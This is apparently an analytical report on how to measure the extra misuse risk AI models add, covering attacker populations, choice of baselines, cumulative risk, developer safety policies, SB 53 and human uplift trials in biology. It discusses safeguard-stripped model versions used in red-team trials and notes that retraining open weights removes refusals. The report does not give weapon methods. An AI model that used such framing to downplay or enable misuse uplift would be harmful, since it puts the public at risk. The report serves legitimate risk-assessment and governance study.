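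AI could also change people's intentions by making an attack look achievable. If the share of novices who intend harm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of novice attackers goes from 0.001 to 0.006. AI then adds 0.005 expected attackers instead of 0.002, partly because the novice who was already capable has become more likely to attack.

### The case for novices and the case for experts

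Those who focus on novices argue that novices far outnumber experts, so even if very few people want to cause mass death, more of them will be novices than experts. One objection is that such attacks hardly ever happen. *Going Viral*, an article in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, reports that only 38 of more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons.

That record could mean that few terrorists want such weapons, or that many would use them but can't make them. It can't show which explanation is right, because hardly anyone has had the ability to make them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours the second explanation, and expects many people and groups to be motivated if the technology became widely available. If so, AI could enable many attackers who don't appear in the historical record. If the first explanation is right,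 most novices who gain the ability will never attack anyone.

The argument for counting experts' costs is that experts need less help. Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted in CTC Sentinel (2022), thinks the most significant new risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, groups backed by hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Experts can also tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should be able to exploit a new model before novices can. So a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial might react years too late.

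An expert who could already carry out the attack adds to the absolute risk but not to the marginal risk, unless AI lets them do it more often or do more damage. The experts who matter most for marginal risk are those one or two skill levels short of being able to carry it out. Experts won't always be the first to benefit, however. A model that explains the basics well could help beginners a great deal without helping specialists, so assessors can't rely on expert trials alone for early warning.

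Experts are also harder to study. A recent graduate and a laboratory head with 20 years of practice are both experts, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

### The risk-chain model

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model of the same dispute. An attacker must pass *N* independent steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, *s*(*x*), where *x* is power. The number of attackers, *n*(*x*), falls steeply as power increases. The expected number of successes at each level of power is then:

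successes = *n*(*x*) × *s*(*x*)^*N*

In this model, the likely culprit is a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But when the chain gets shorter, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely culprits.

An AI system that does just one step of an attack for everybody can change which group of attackers is the bigger danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of completing each step, and ten powerful attackers each have a 90% chance. If the attack takes five steps, the weak group averages one success and the powerful group 5.9. If the AI system does one of those steps for everybody, the averages rise to 10 and 6.6.

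The result depends on which step the AI removes. Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Suppose one of the five steps gives weak attackers a chance of only one in 1,000. They would then average 0.01 successes. Removing an easy step would raise this to 0.1, still far below the powerful group's average, while removing the hard step would raise it to 10.

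Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, thinks the hardest step by far is finding out whether a new organism would spread in the real world. He calls it tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and concludes that only well-resourced attackers could cause a global catastrophe. He bases the figure on reasoning, not measurement. He also presents Sandberg and Nelson as saying that small actors make up the bulk of the danger, but their abstract says this only of short chains. His argument concerns new organisms. He expects defenders to cope better with known ones, but a known disease could still do great harm.

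### What happens with real estimates

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives estimates that can replace the invented ones. They cover individuals or groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic, with and without coaching from a hypothetical future AI system. Multiplying these estimates together gives the last two rows of the table.

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
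|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory ability, without AI → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People who would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of all expected attacks | 70% → 18% | 23% → 63% | 8% → 19% |
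| Share of the attacks that AI adds | 10% | 69% | 21% |

On these estimates, both sides of the dispute are partly right, since PhDs account for most of the risk without AI, while people without PhDs account for 90% of the risk AI adds. But the scenario assumes that AI helps graduates enormously. If AI doubled the PhDs' success rate and did nothing for anyone else, expected attacks would still rise by 70%, and a trial with novices would show no uplift.

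The numbers for intent are the weakest. Righetti gives a range of 0.03 to 3 per million for PhDs. At the bottom of that range, PhDs would be no more likely to try than other graduates, and their share of the risk without AI would fall from 70% to 19%. The steps may also not be independent because, as Righetti points out, someone capable enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably better than average at the other steps.

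How long would-be attackers would persist also matters. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. In a survey of specialists, the median forecast of a science graduate's chance of laboratory success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Most would-be attackers would therefore give up before they had much chance of success. AI would have to speed up their learning a lot in the first few months to make a large difference, and an assessor who records only final skill would miss that speedup.

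### Is inexperience a barrier?

How far a novice is from the gate depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. In October 2026, scientists at the biosecurity group SecureBio argued that it is a weak barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four others, sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

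- Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one.
- Following a documented procedure, and recognising common failures, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the last kind of skill is a real obstacle, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which plenty of people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

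The argument depends on the premise that basic skills are enough for a weapon, but these figures show only that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. Most of the students also had teachers, working equipment and no need to hide.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet factory in Kazakhstan received samples and detailed instructions for an anthrax weapon, yet needed five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the weapon's designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing. Some of the know-how was spread across the team, so no single member had all of it. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise argues that laboratory skill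 comes from hands-on mentorship rather than reading.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions can be insufficient even for trained staff. But the factory was making a military weapon, and a lone attacker might settle for much less. Righetti also notes that many of the standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since. On the other hand, predictions of garage bioweapons have a poor record. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* already challenged them in 2014, quoting a 2008 article's scenario of almost anyone creating new organisms at home.

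Both sides think expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether a harmful project requires it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave novices no significant gain on the main outcome, which supports the sceptics' view for that year's models. For later models, assessors would learn more by recording how long novices take to acquire each skill with and without AI than by treating "tacit knowledge" as a single obstacle that a novice either overcomes or doesn't.

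### Who can get the help

Access to AI also differs between attackers. Experts consulted in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence* concluded that a wider range of people could become able to develop biological weapons as the work requires less money and staff. By the same reasoning, lowering the barriers to using a capable AI model could also widen that range.

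| Condition | Whom it holds back | Whom it barely affects |
|---|---|---|
| Price | People who can't pay for the best models or for long use | Salaried professionals and profitable gangs |
| Hardware | People with only a laptop, if they want to run a large model themselves | Organisations with their own servers |
| Language | People whose language the model handles badly | Fluent speakers of a language it handles well |
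| Account checks | Strangers, and anyone afraid of leaving a record | Insiders whose jobs are genuine |
| Refusals | People who stop when the model declines | People with an unguarded model of their own |

Releasing a model's weights openly removes account checks, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove its refusals. The download is usually free, so the main limits become hardware and the skill to run the model.

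Suppose that, in the earlier example, all 100 skilled people can get the AI system but only a tenth of the novices can. The system then adds 0.2 capable people among the novices instead of two. If half of the novices later get an equally able open-weight model, the increase is one. These figures assume that the novices with access are typical. Determined attackers will probably try harder than most to get access, so the true figures could be higher.

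A specialist asked to check whether the information in an AI answer is already public will know what to search for, and may find in minutes what a beginner would never find. Assessors sometimes dismiss an answer because the information is public, and so may overlook how much it would help a beginner. According to Righetti, many instructions are online but scattered across papers or missing details, so a non-expert can get stuck. *How to solve AI biosecurity* quotes a *New York Times* investigation which found that public chatbots set out dangerous information in clear, organised detail rather than just passing it on. For a beginner, that organisation may be the uplift, even if every fact was already online.

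But the transcripts have the same weakness as red-teaming, since nobody learned what a beginner could have done with the answers. The person asking may also have known what to ask, so a trial of this kind of help should let novices choose their own questions.

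## Choosing the baseline

An AI system's added risk depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Suppose 30% of novices complete a proxy task with a new AI model. The table gives invented success rates for the same task under seven baselines.

| Baseline | Success rate | The new model adds | Decision it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 28 points | Whether a test is hard enough | Hardly any attacker works without a search engine |
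| Internet search | 10% | 20 points | Whether a chatbot adds anything to ordinary research | Search engines now give AI answers too |
| AI as of 2023 | 12% | 18 points | How much AI has added over the years | It credits this model with gains that earlier models already brought |
| Developer's previous model | 25% | 5 points | How much new testing an update needs | Many small steps can hide a large change |
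| Best open-weight model | 26% | 4 points | Whether to publish a model's weights, or how well to guard them | Attackers may lack the hardware or skill to run it |
| Competitor's model | 30% | 0 points | Whether a safeguard still stops anyone | The competitor may fix or withdraw its model |
| Human expert | 60% | −30 points | Whether AI can replace a scarce specialist | A model far below expert level can still help a novice |

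The new model is equally capable in every row, but its developer could truthfully report that it adds 28 percentage points or nothing, depending on the baseline.

### What each baseline is good for

A no-tools baseline mainly checks the test itself. If people with no help already do well, the task is too easy to reveal much uplift. In a no-AI baseline, by contrast, attackers keep their ordinary tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* starts from a world where AI gives attackers no significant benefit, then estimates the risk when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The result could help a government plan its defences, but it covers AI as a whole, so a developer can't use it to find out how much risk one more model would add.

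*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that tests of biological and cyber risk usually compare a model with internet search, explicitly or implicitly. This comparison was clear when search engines returned only links. Now that they also write answers, two trials run a few years apart could have different baselines under the same description.

Fixing the baseline to a date avoids this drift. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, uses a dated baseline in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

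The baseline's date matters because, if the baseline moves, one model crossing the threshold could prevent later models from crossing it. Once attackers can use one model in place of the specialist, the next model replaces nobody. If the baseline is fixed at 2023, the second model crosses the threshold just as the first did.

Using the AI of 2023 as a baseline has practical problems, though. People can still run open-weight models from that year, but a closed model is available only while its developer keeps it running. Other things have changed since then, including defences and the price of equipment. An assessor who wants to isolate the effect of AI should give both groups today's equipment and vary only the AI.

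The developer's previous model is a suitable baseline for routine updates. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used this baseline in 2024 to assess an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If an update is no more capable than its predecessor, the earlier safety findings probably still apply. But if the predecessor was already dangerous, an equally capable update is dangerous too.

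The best open-weight model is a firmer baseline than a competitor's closed one, because nobody can withdraw it once it is released. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 OpenAI study, used both kinds of baseline to assess a worst-case version of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model family, before its release. That version did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" danger level for biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, it might add slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance what was available.

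The comparison with o3 indirectly tested gpt-oss against OpenAI's own danger level, while the comparison with open-weight models tested what the release would add to what people could already download. Neither shows how much gpt-oss would help an attacker who otherwise had only the technology of 2023. That figure could have been much larger without making the study's verdict wrong.

Assessors need more care when they compare an open-weight model with a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive checks for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. But an open-weight model of equal ability lacks a closed model's lasting safeguards, so releasing it might let attackers do much more with AI even if it adds no new capabilities. The framework also warns that a comparison at release isn't enough, since users can keep modifying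 the model.

An expert baseline is useful when a shortage of specialists is the main limit on misuse. It is of little use for assessing the added risk from people who could never have hired a specialist, such as novice email fraudsters.

### How small additions accumulate

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen warn that as developers move from pre-AI to post-AI baselines, each new model can look safe compared with the most dangerous one already available, while the total risk grows until it is unacceptable.

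Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the last. If *R*₀ is the original risk, the risk after *n* models is:

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × 1.1^*n*

| Model | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 10% | 21% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10% over the model before it, the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level, but all ten reports give the increase as 10%. The same percentage also means more added harm each time. If there were 1,000 successful attacks a year at the start, the first model adds 100 and the tenth adds 236.

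*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms. Such figures would show that each increase in this example is larger than the last, but a reader would still have to add them up to see the total.

A limit on the risk each release adds wouldn't stop risk from accumulating. Under a limit of 20%, a developer could not release a model that added 60%, but it could make five releases that each added 10%, for a total of 61%. *Marginal risk is BS*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem and adds that several developers increase the risk at the same time. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. The post's author had seen nobody propose a limit on the rate of increase. Such a limit would have to cover the whole industry, because the combined increase could be too fast even if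 each company stayed within its own limit.

The calculation assumes that each model is more capable than the one before. If ten developers release equally capable models at about the same time, and an attacker needs only one, the total increase may be 10% rather than 159%. In that case, a pre-AI baseline can mislead, because all ten developers would report the same increase since 2023 and a reader who added up their figures would count it ten times.

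A pre-AI baseline shows how much risk AI has added so far, while a post-AI baseline shows how much of that risk one developer could prevent by withholding one model. A release decision needs both figures. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about what drives the risk, and to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Somebody has to track that total, and a developer doesn't track it by measuring only the risk its latest model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that risk across the industry could rise without anyone detecting it.

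*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says that comparing a new model with existing ones has some value. But it rejects as a "slippery slope" the argument that a developer may release open weights because they are only a little riskier than its previous ones. The objection is strongest for open-weight models because a developer that later finds the total risk too high can't withdraw any of the earlier releases.

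### What company policies provide

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at GovAI, a research group in London, counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of the frameworks referred, some only implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table shows the wording the researchers examined.

| Company and date of document | Comparison with other models or tools |
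|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards after a rival's unguarded release if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It could adjust security for a model no more capable than "other publicly available models that have weaker security" |
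| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers uplift "over and above currently available tools and information", including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Amazon's clause is the mildest. It gives internet search as its example of an existing tool and doesn't mention other AI models. Google DeepMind's clause can be read in different ways. The sentence in the table is about security, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets the document as letting the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors, and lowers the company's score for defining acceptable risk as a result.

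Meta's wording sets the hardest test to meet. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would reach the critical threshold, because the catastrophe could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues describe a similar puzzle in law. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable.

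OpenAI's clause has more conditions than the others. The company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system. It must then announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). It may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September. The announcement rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

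Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. On 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current. The clause about lowering safeguards is gone, but competitors now matter more to the policy as a whole. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever others did, and the clause was an exception. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

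The new policy also sets rules for arguing from marginal risk, which it defines as pointing to the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The rules apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on its small share of that risk to justify going ahead. It must then report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
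- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The company must also state the absolute risk that remains from each threat with its safeguards in place. This comes close to what Alaga and Chen asked for. Readers will learn more than under the 2025 policy, but Anthropic has promised less about how low the risk will be.

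Opinions on this trade-off differ. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

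### Would one developer's restraint make a difference?

The case for comparing with competitors is that careful developers do not control the total risk. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve safety while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would determine the pace of development. The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI makes the narrower argument that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards.

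How much less depends on how many attackers switch to the rival. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a guarded model and its safeguards stop 900 of them. The rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards.

extra attackers helped by removing the safeguards = attackers stopped × share who would not have switched

If all 900 attackers would have switched to the competitor's model, removing the safeguards changes nothing. If a third of them would have given up instead, removing the safeguards helps 300 more attackers. An assessor who uses the competitor's model as the baseline assumes that nobody would have given up, and so reports an added risk of zero.

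Williams and colleagues doubt that assumption. Attackers may not know that the unguarded model exists or what it can do, so they may choose a more famous but less capable one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but the difficulty of running an open-weight model would hold back novices more than experts, so the same competitor could be a good baseline for experts but a poor one for novices.

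Even attackers who switch to another developer's unguarded model may gain if the first developer removes its safeguards. Two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone, and Williams and colleagues think a second unguarded model would probably add something. Accidental harm, by contrast, depends on how many people use a model, whatever other models exist. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, more people are hurt as more people use it.

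Judging a rival's model is also hard. The developer must establish what the rival's model can do, how strong its safeguards are, and whether weakening the developer's own safeguards would raise the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not yet tell whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold, and it knows less about other companies' models. Published scores may come from different tests or overstate a model's abilities, and companies keep some safeguards secret. A developer under commercial pressure has reason to overrate a rival's abilities and underrate its safeguards, since both mistakes let the developer spend less on its own safeguards. Open-weight models are again the better baseline because anyone can test them.

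Developers may also all weaken their safeguards toward the level of the least careful one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* described in 2024 how each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this decline without necessarily stopping it. Suppose every developer's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and then one developer's fall to 50%. If the rest settle at 55%, each can say that it is more protective than that competitor, although the share of attackers who get past its own safeguards has risen from 10% to 45%.

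Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and doesn't yet have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with such models have strong arguments that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay. All of this requires strong evidence about competitors, which is hard to get.

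On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei, had long rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers build and guard their models, and that this matters enormously when many companies can build powerful AI. The pause's effect on misuse will depend partly on the share in the formula above, because some people who would have misused the new models may turn to a competitor.

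### Objections to the standard itself

*Marginal risk is BS* objects to the whole marginal-risk approach. The post imagines a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding out that a second laboratory is equally careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. People don't generally accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for putting lives at risk, and the post argues that developers should agree not to build any AI with unacceptable risks.

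The laboratory example is a better argument against careless use of marginal risk than against the concept itself. If the two laboratories leak independently, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 1.99%. The second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as its absolute risk of 1%, so it would be unacceptable under a correct assessment of marginal risk too. Another developer's recklessness reduces a company's marginal risk only when both companies' models would lead to the same damage, as when an attacker needs just one unguarded model and can easily get either.

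People in biosecurity do sometimes use the reasoning that the post rejects. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may think another laboratory adds fairly little risk. But unlike AI developers, those laboratories work under strict regulation.

The post also argues that marginal risk can't be very small when there are only three to ten leading developers. On a simple view, each developer's share is a third to a tenth of the total, which is still far too much if the total is a serious chance of human extinction. A commenter answered with a deliberately simple model in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that it has failed to make its AI safe.

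| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The post's author accepted the correction but noted that the simple view is more accurate when the risks are smaller. With three independent 1% risks, for example, the third adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of the total.

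But the commenter's model also supports the author's broader complaint. Each of the three developers can regard itself as the third, since the other two would go ahead without it. If all three reported honestly, each would report a marginal risk of 2.9 percentage points, or 8.6 in total, leaving about 80 points of the 89.3% chance of disaster unreported. As the discussion also acknowledged, the calculation leaves out any chance that the developers agree to stop together. A developer can use marginal risk to see what it would achieve by stopping alone, but a government that could stop all three needs the total.

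Another commenter objected that nobody justifies building such AI by saying their marginal risk is small, and that developers build it because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good future. The author replied that the criticism was of how institutions use marginal risk, whatever individuals' motives. Anthropic's policy accommodates both arguments, since it requires a report that relies on marginal risk to explain the benefits of going ahead as well.

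Supporters of relative standards can point to the European transport rule GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"). Like a post-AI baseline, it compares a new system with what already exists, but it permits no increase in risk. If each new system is at least as safe as the last, ten successive systems cannot multiply the risk by 2.6.

A new train also usually replaces an old one and removes its risk, whereas a new AI model is often added to the older ones, and open-weight models stay in circulation indefinitely. The transport rule would therefore be much stricter for AI than a rule that permits small additions, and it gives little support to a developer that wants to weaken its safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

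### What the law counts as available elsewhere

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk excludes information a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't discount an answer just because a competitor's chatbot would give the same one. For information, the baseline is close to a pre-AI one, although it could drift as AI writes more of the text on the web. Anthropic deals with the law's definition in separate documents, so its legal reports and its own policy may use different baselines.

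Williams and colleagues read the security commitment in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as allowing comparison with open-weight models. This comparison makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. They find it less clear whether a developer may use competitors' models as the baseline for safety measures, such as those that prevent misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the code must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions. A company that used a competitor's model as its baseline would presumably have to defend that choice in its explanation.

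An exclusion for public information covers only information, and an attacker also needs time and skill. Suppose that all the information for a fraud is already online. Finding, checking and combining it takes a skilled person 300 hours, and only one novice in 100 manages it. With an AI model, the skilled person needs 10 hours and 20 novices in 100 succeed. An assessor who counted only new information would report no added risk, even though the model cut the skilled person's time by 97% and made novices 20 times as likely to succeed.

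The words "substantially similar form" in SB 53 may narrow this gap. A clear answer to an attacker's exact question is arguably different in form from the same facts scattered across 50 papers. A developer could argue the opposite, and the outcome would depend on how regulators and courts read the phrase. The exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't cover work that an AI system carries out itself, such as a cyberattack, even if every technique it used was already public.

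An assessor can set the baseline by asking whether a particular attacker, with the time and skill they have, would have found the information and been able to use it without the AI. A novice with a month and an expert with a year may need different baselines, even if both have the same internet access.

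## Biological weapons: success rates against internet access

Most studies of whether AI would help people make biological weapons use the same design. Two groups get the same amount of time, one with only the internet and the other with AI as well, and researchers compare the quality of their work or the share of people who succeed. This is a fixed-budget measure of skill or quality, with internet search as the baseline. Anthropic justifies that baseline by saying that the internet is the most accessible alternative.

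The design is practical because everyone stops at the same time and a success rate is easy to explain. But a success rate doesn't measure how much money people spent, and it shows little about how long they took, since someone who succeeds in the first week counts the same as someone who succeeds in the last. Several of the results below look different on another measure.

### Written plans

In the first large studies, participants planned attacks on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, had 36 people with varying experience plan attacks. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had one of two AI models. The plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was significant. The models had safeguards and often refused to help,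 so the study may have understated what a model without safeguards could do.

OpenAI's 2024 study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but again neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are too old to describe current models, but later researchers kept their design.

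Anthropic ran similar trials on its own models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The uplift found in trials of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

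The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a more demanding version. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no weapons expertise, 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

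The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was fewer than 1.8 failures. The model averaged 4.0 when it worked alone, so the biologists did not measurably improve its performance.

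The apparent size of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview depends on the measure. Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, 35% fewer than the 6.6 averaged by Opus 4.6 users, but neither group produced a complete protocol. A third measure is the chance of writing a protocol with no critical failures. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, that chance would rise about 27-fold, from 0.03% to 0.7%. This is not a serious estimate, because real mistakes tend to cluster in the same weak protocols. But when one mistake is enough to make a protocol fail, a modest improvement in the average can mean a large increase in the chance of success.

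These groups are also too small to rank models reliably. In an earlier trial, ten people using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They may have done better because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, or the difference may be chance.

Fixing the time at 16 hours also hides some of the benefit to experts. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview for the same system card said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. Their median rating was 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time. If an expert would have taken a month longer to write an equally good plan without the model, a trial that scores only the plans doesn't measure the month saved.

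By September 2026, the human tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 no longer included an internet-only group. In one exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI, spent 16 hours working on how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologists were plant-disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. According to Anthropic, the graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from the microbiologists'. The exercise tested whether AI can make up for missing expertise, which is close to the question behind Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons. It did not measure what AI added, because every team used the model. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people are bad at judging AI's effect on their own work.

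Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to do more testing with people and commission independent risk assessments.

### Biology questions on a computer

The largest gains come from tasks that people do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the AI condition could use several leading models from mid-2025. Those in the comparison condition could search the web but had to view results as a plain list of links, because ordinary search pages now show AI summaries.

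Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. The headline result presents this as being 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%. The gain is large on any of these measures, but even with AI the novices got most of the problems wrong.

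On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The results might have been different if both groups had had equal time.

AI models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. An assessor who looked only at the novices' scores would underestimate how much the models could help someone who trusted them more or asked better questions.

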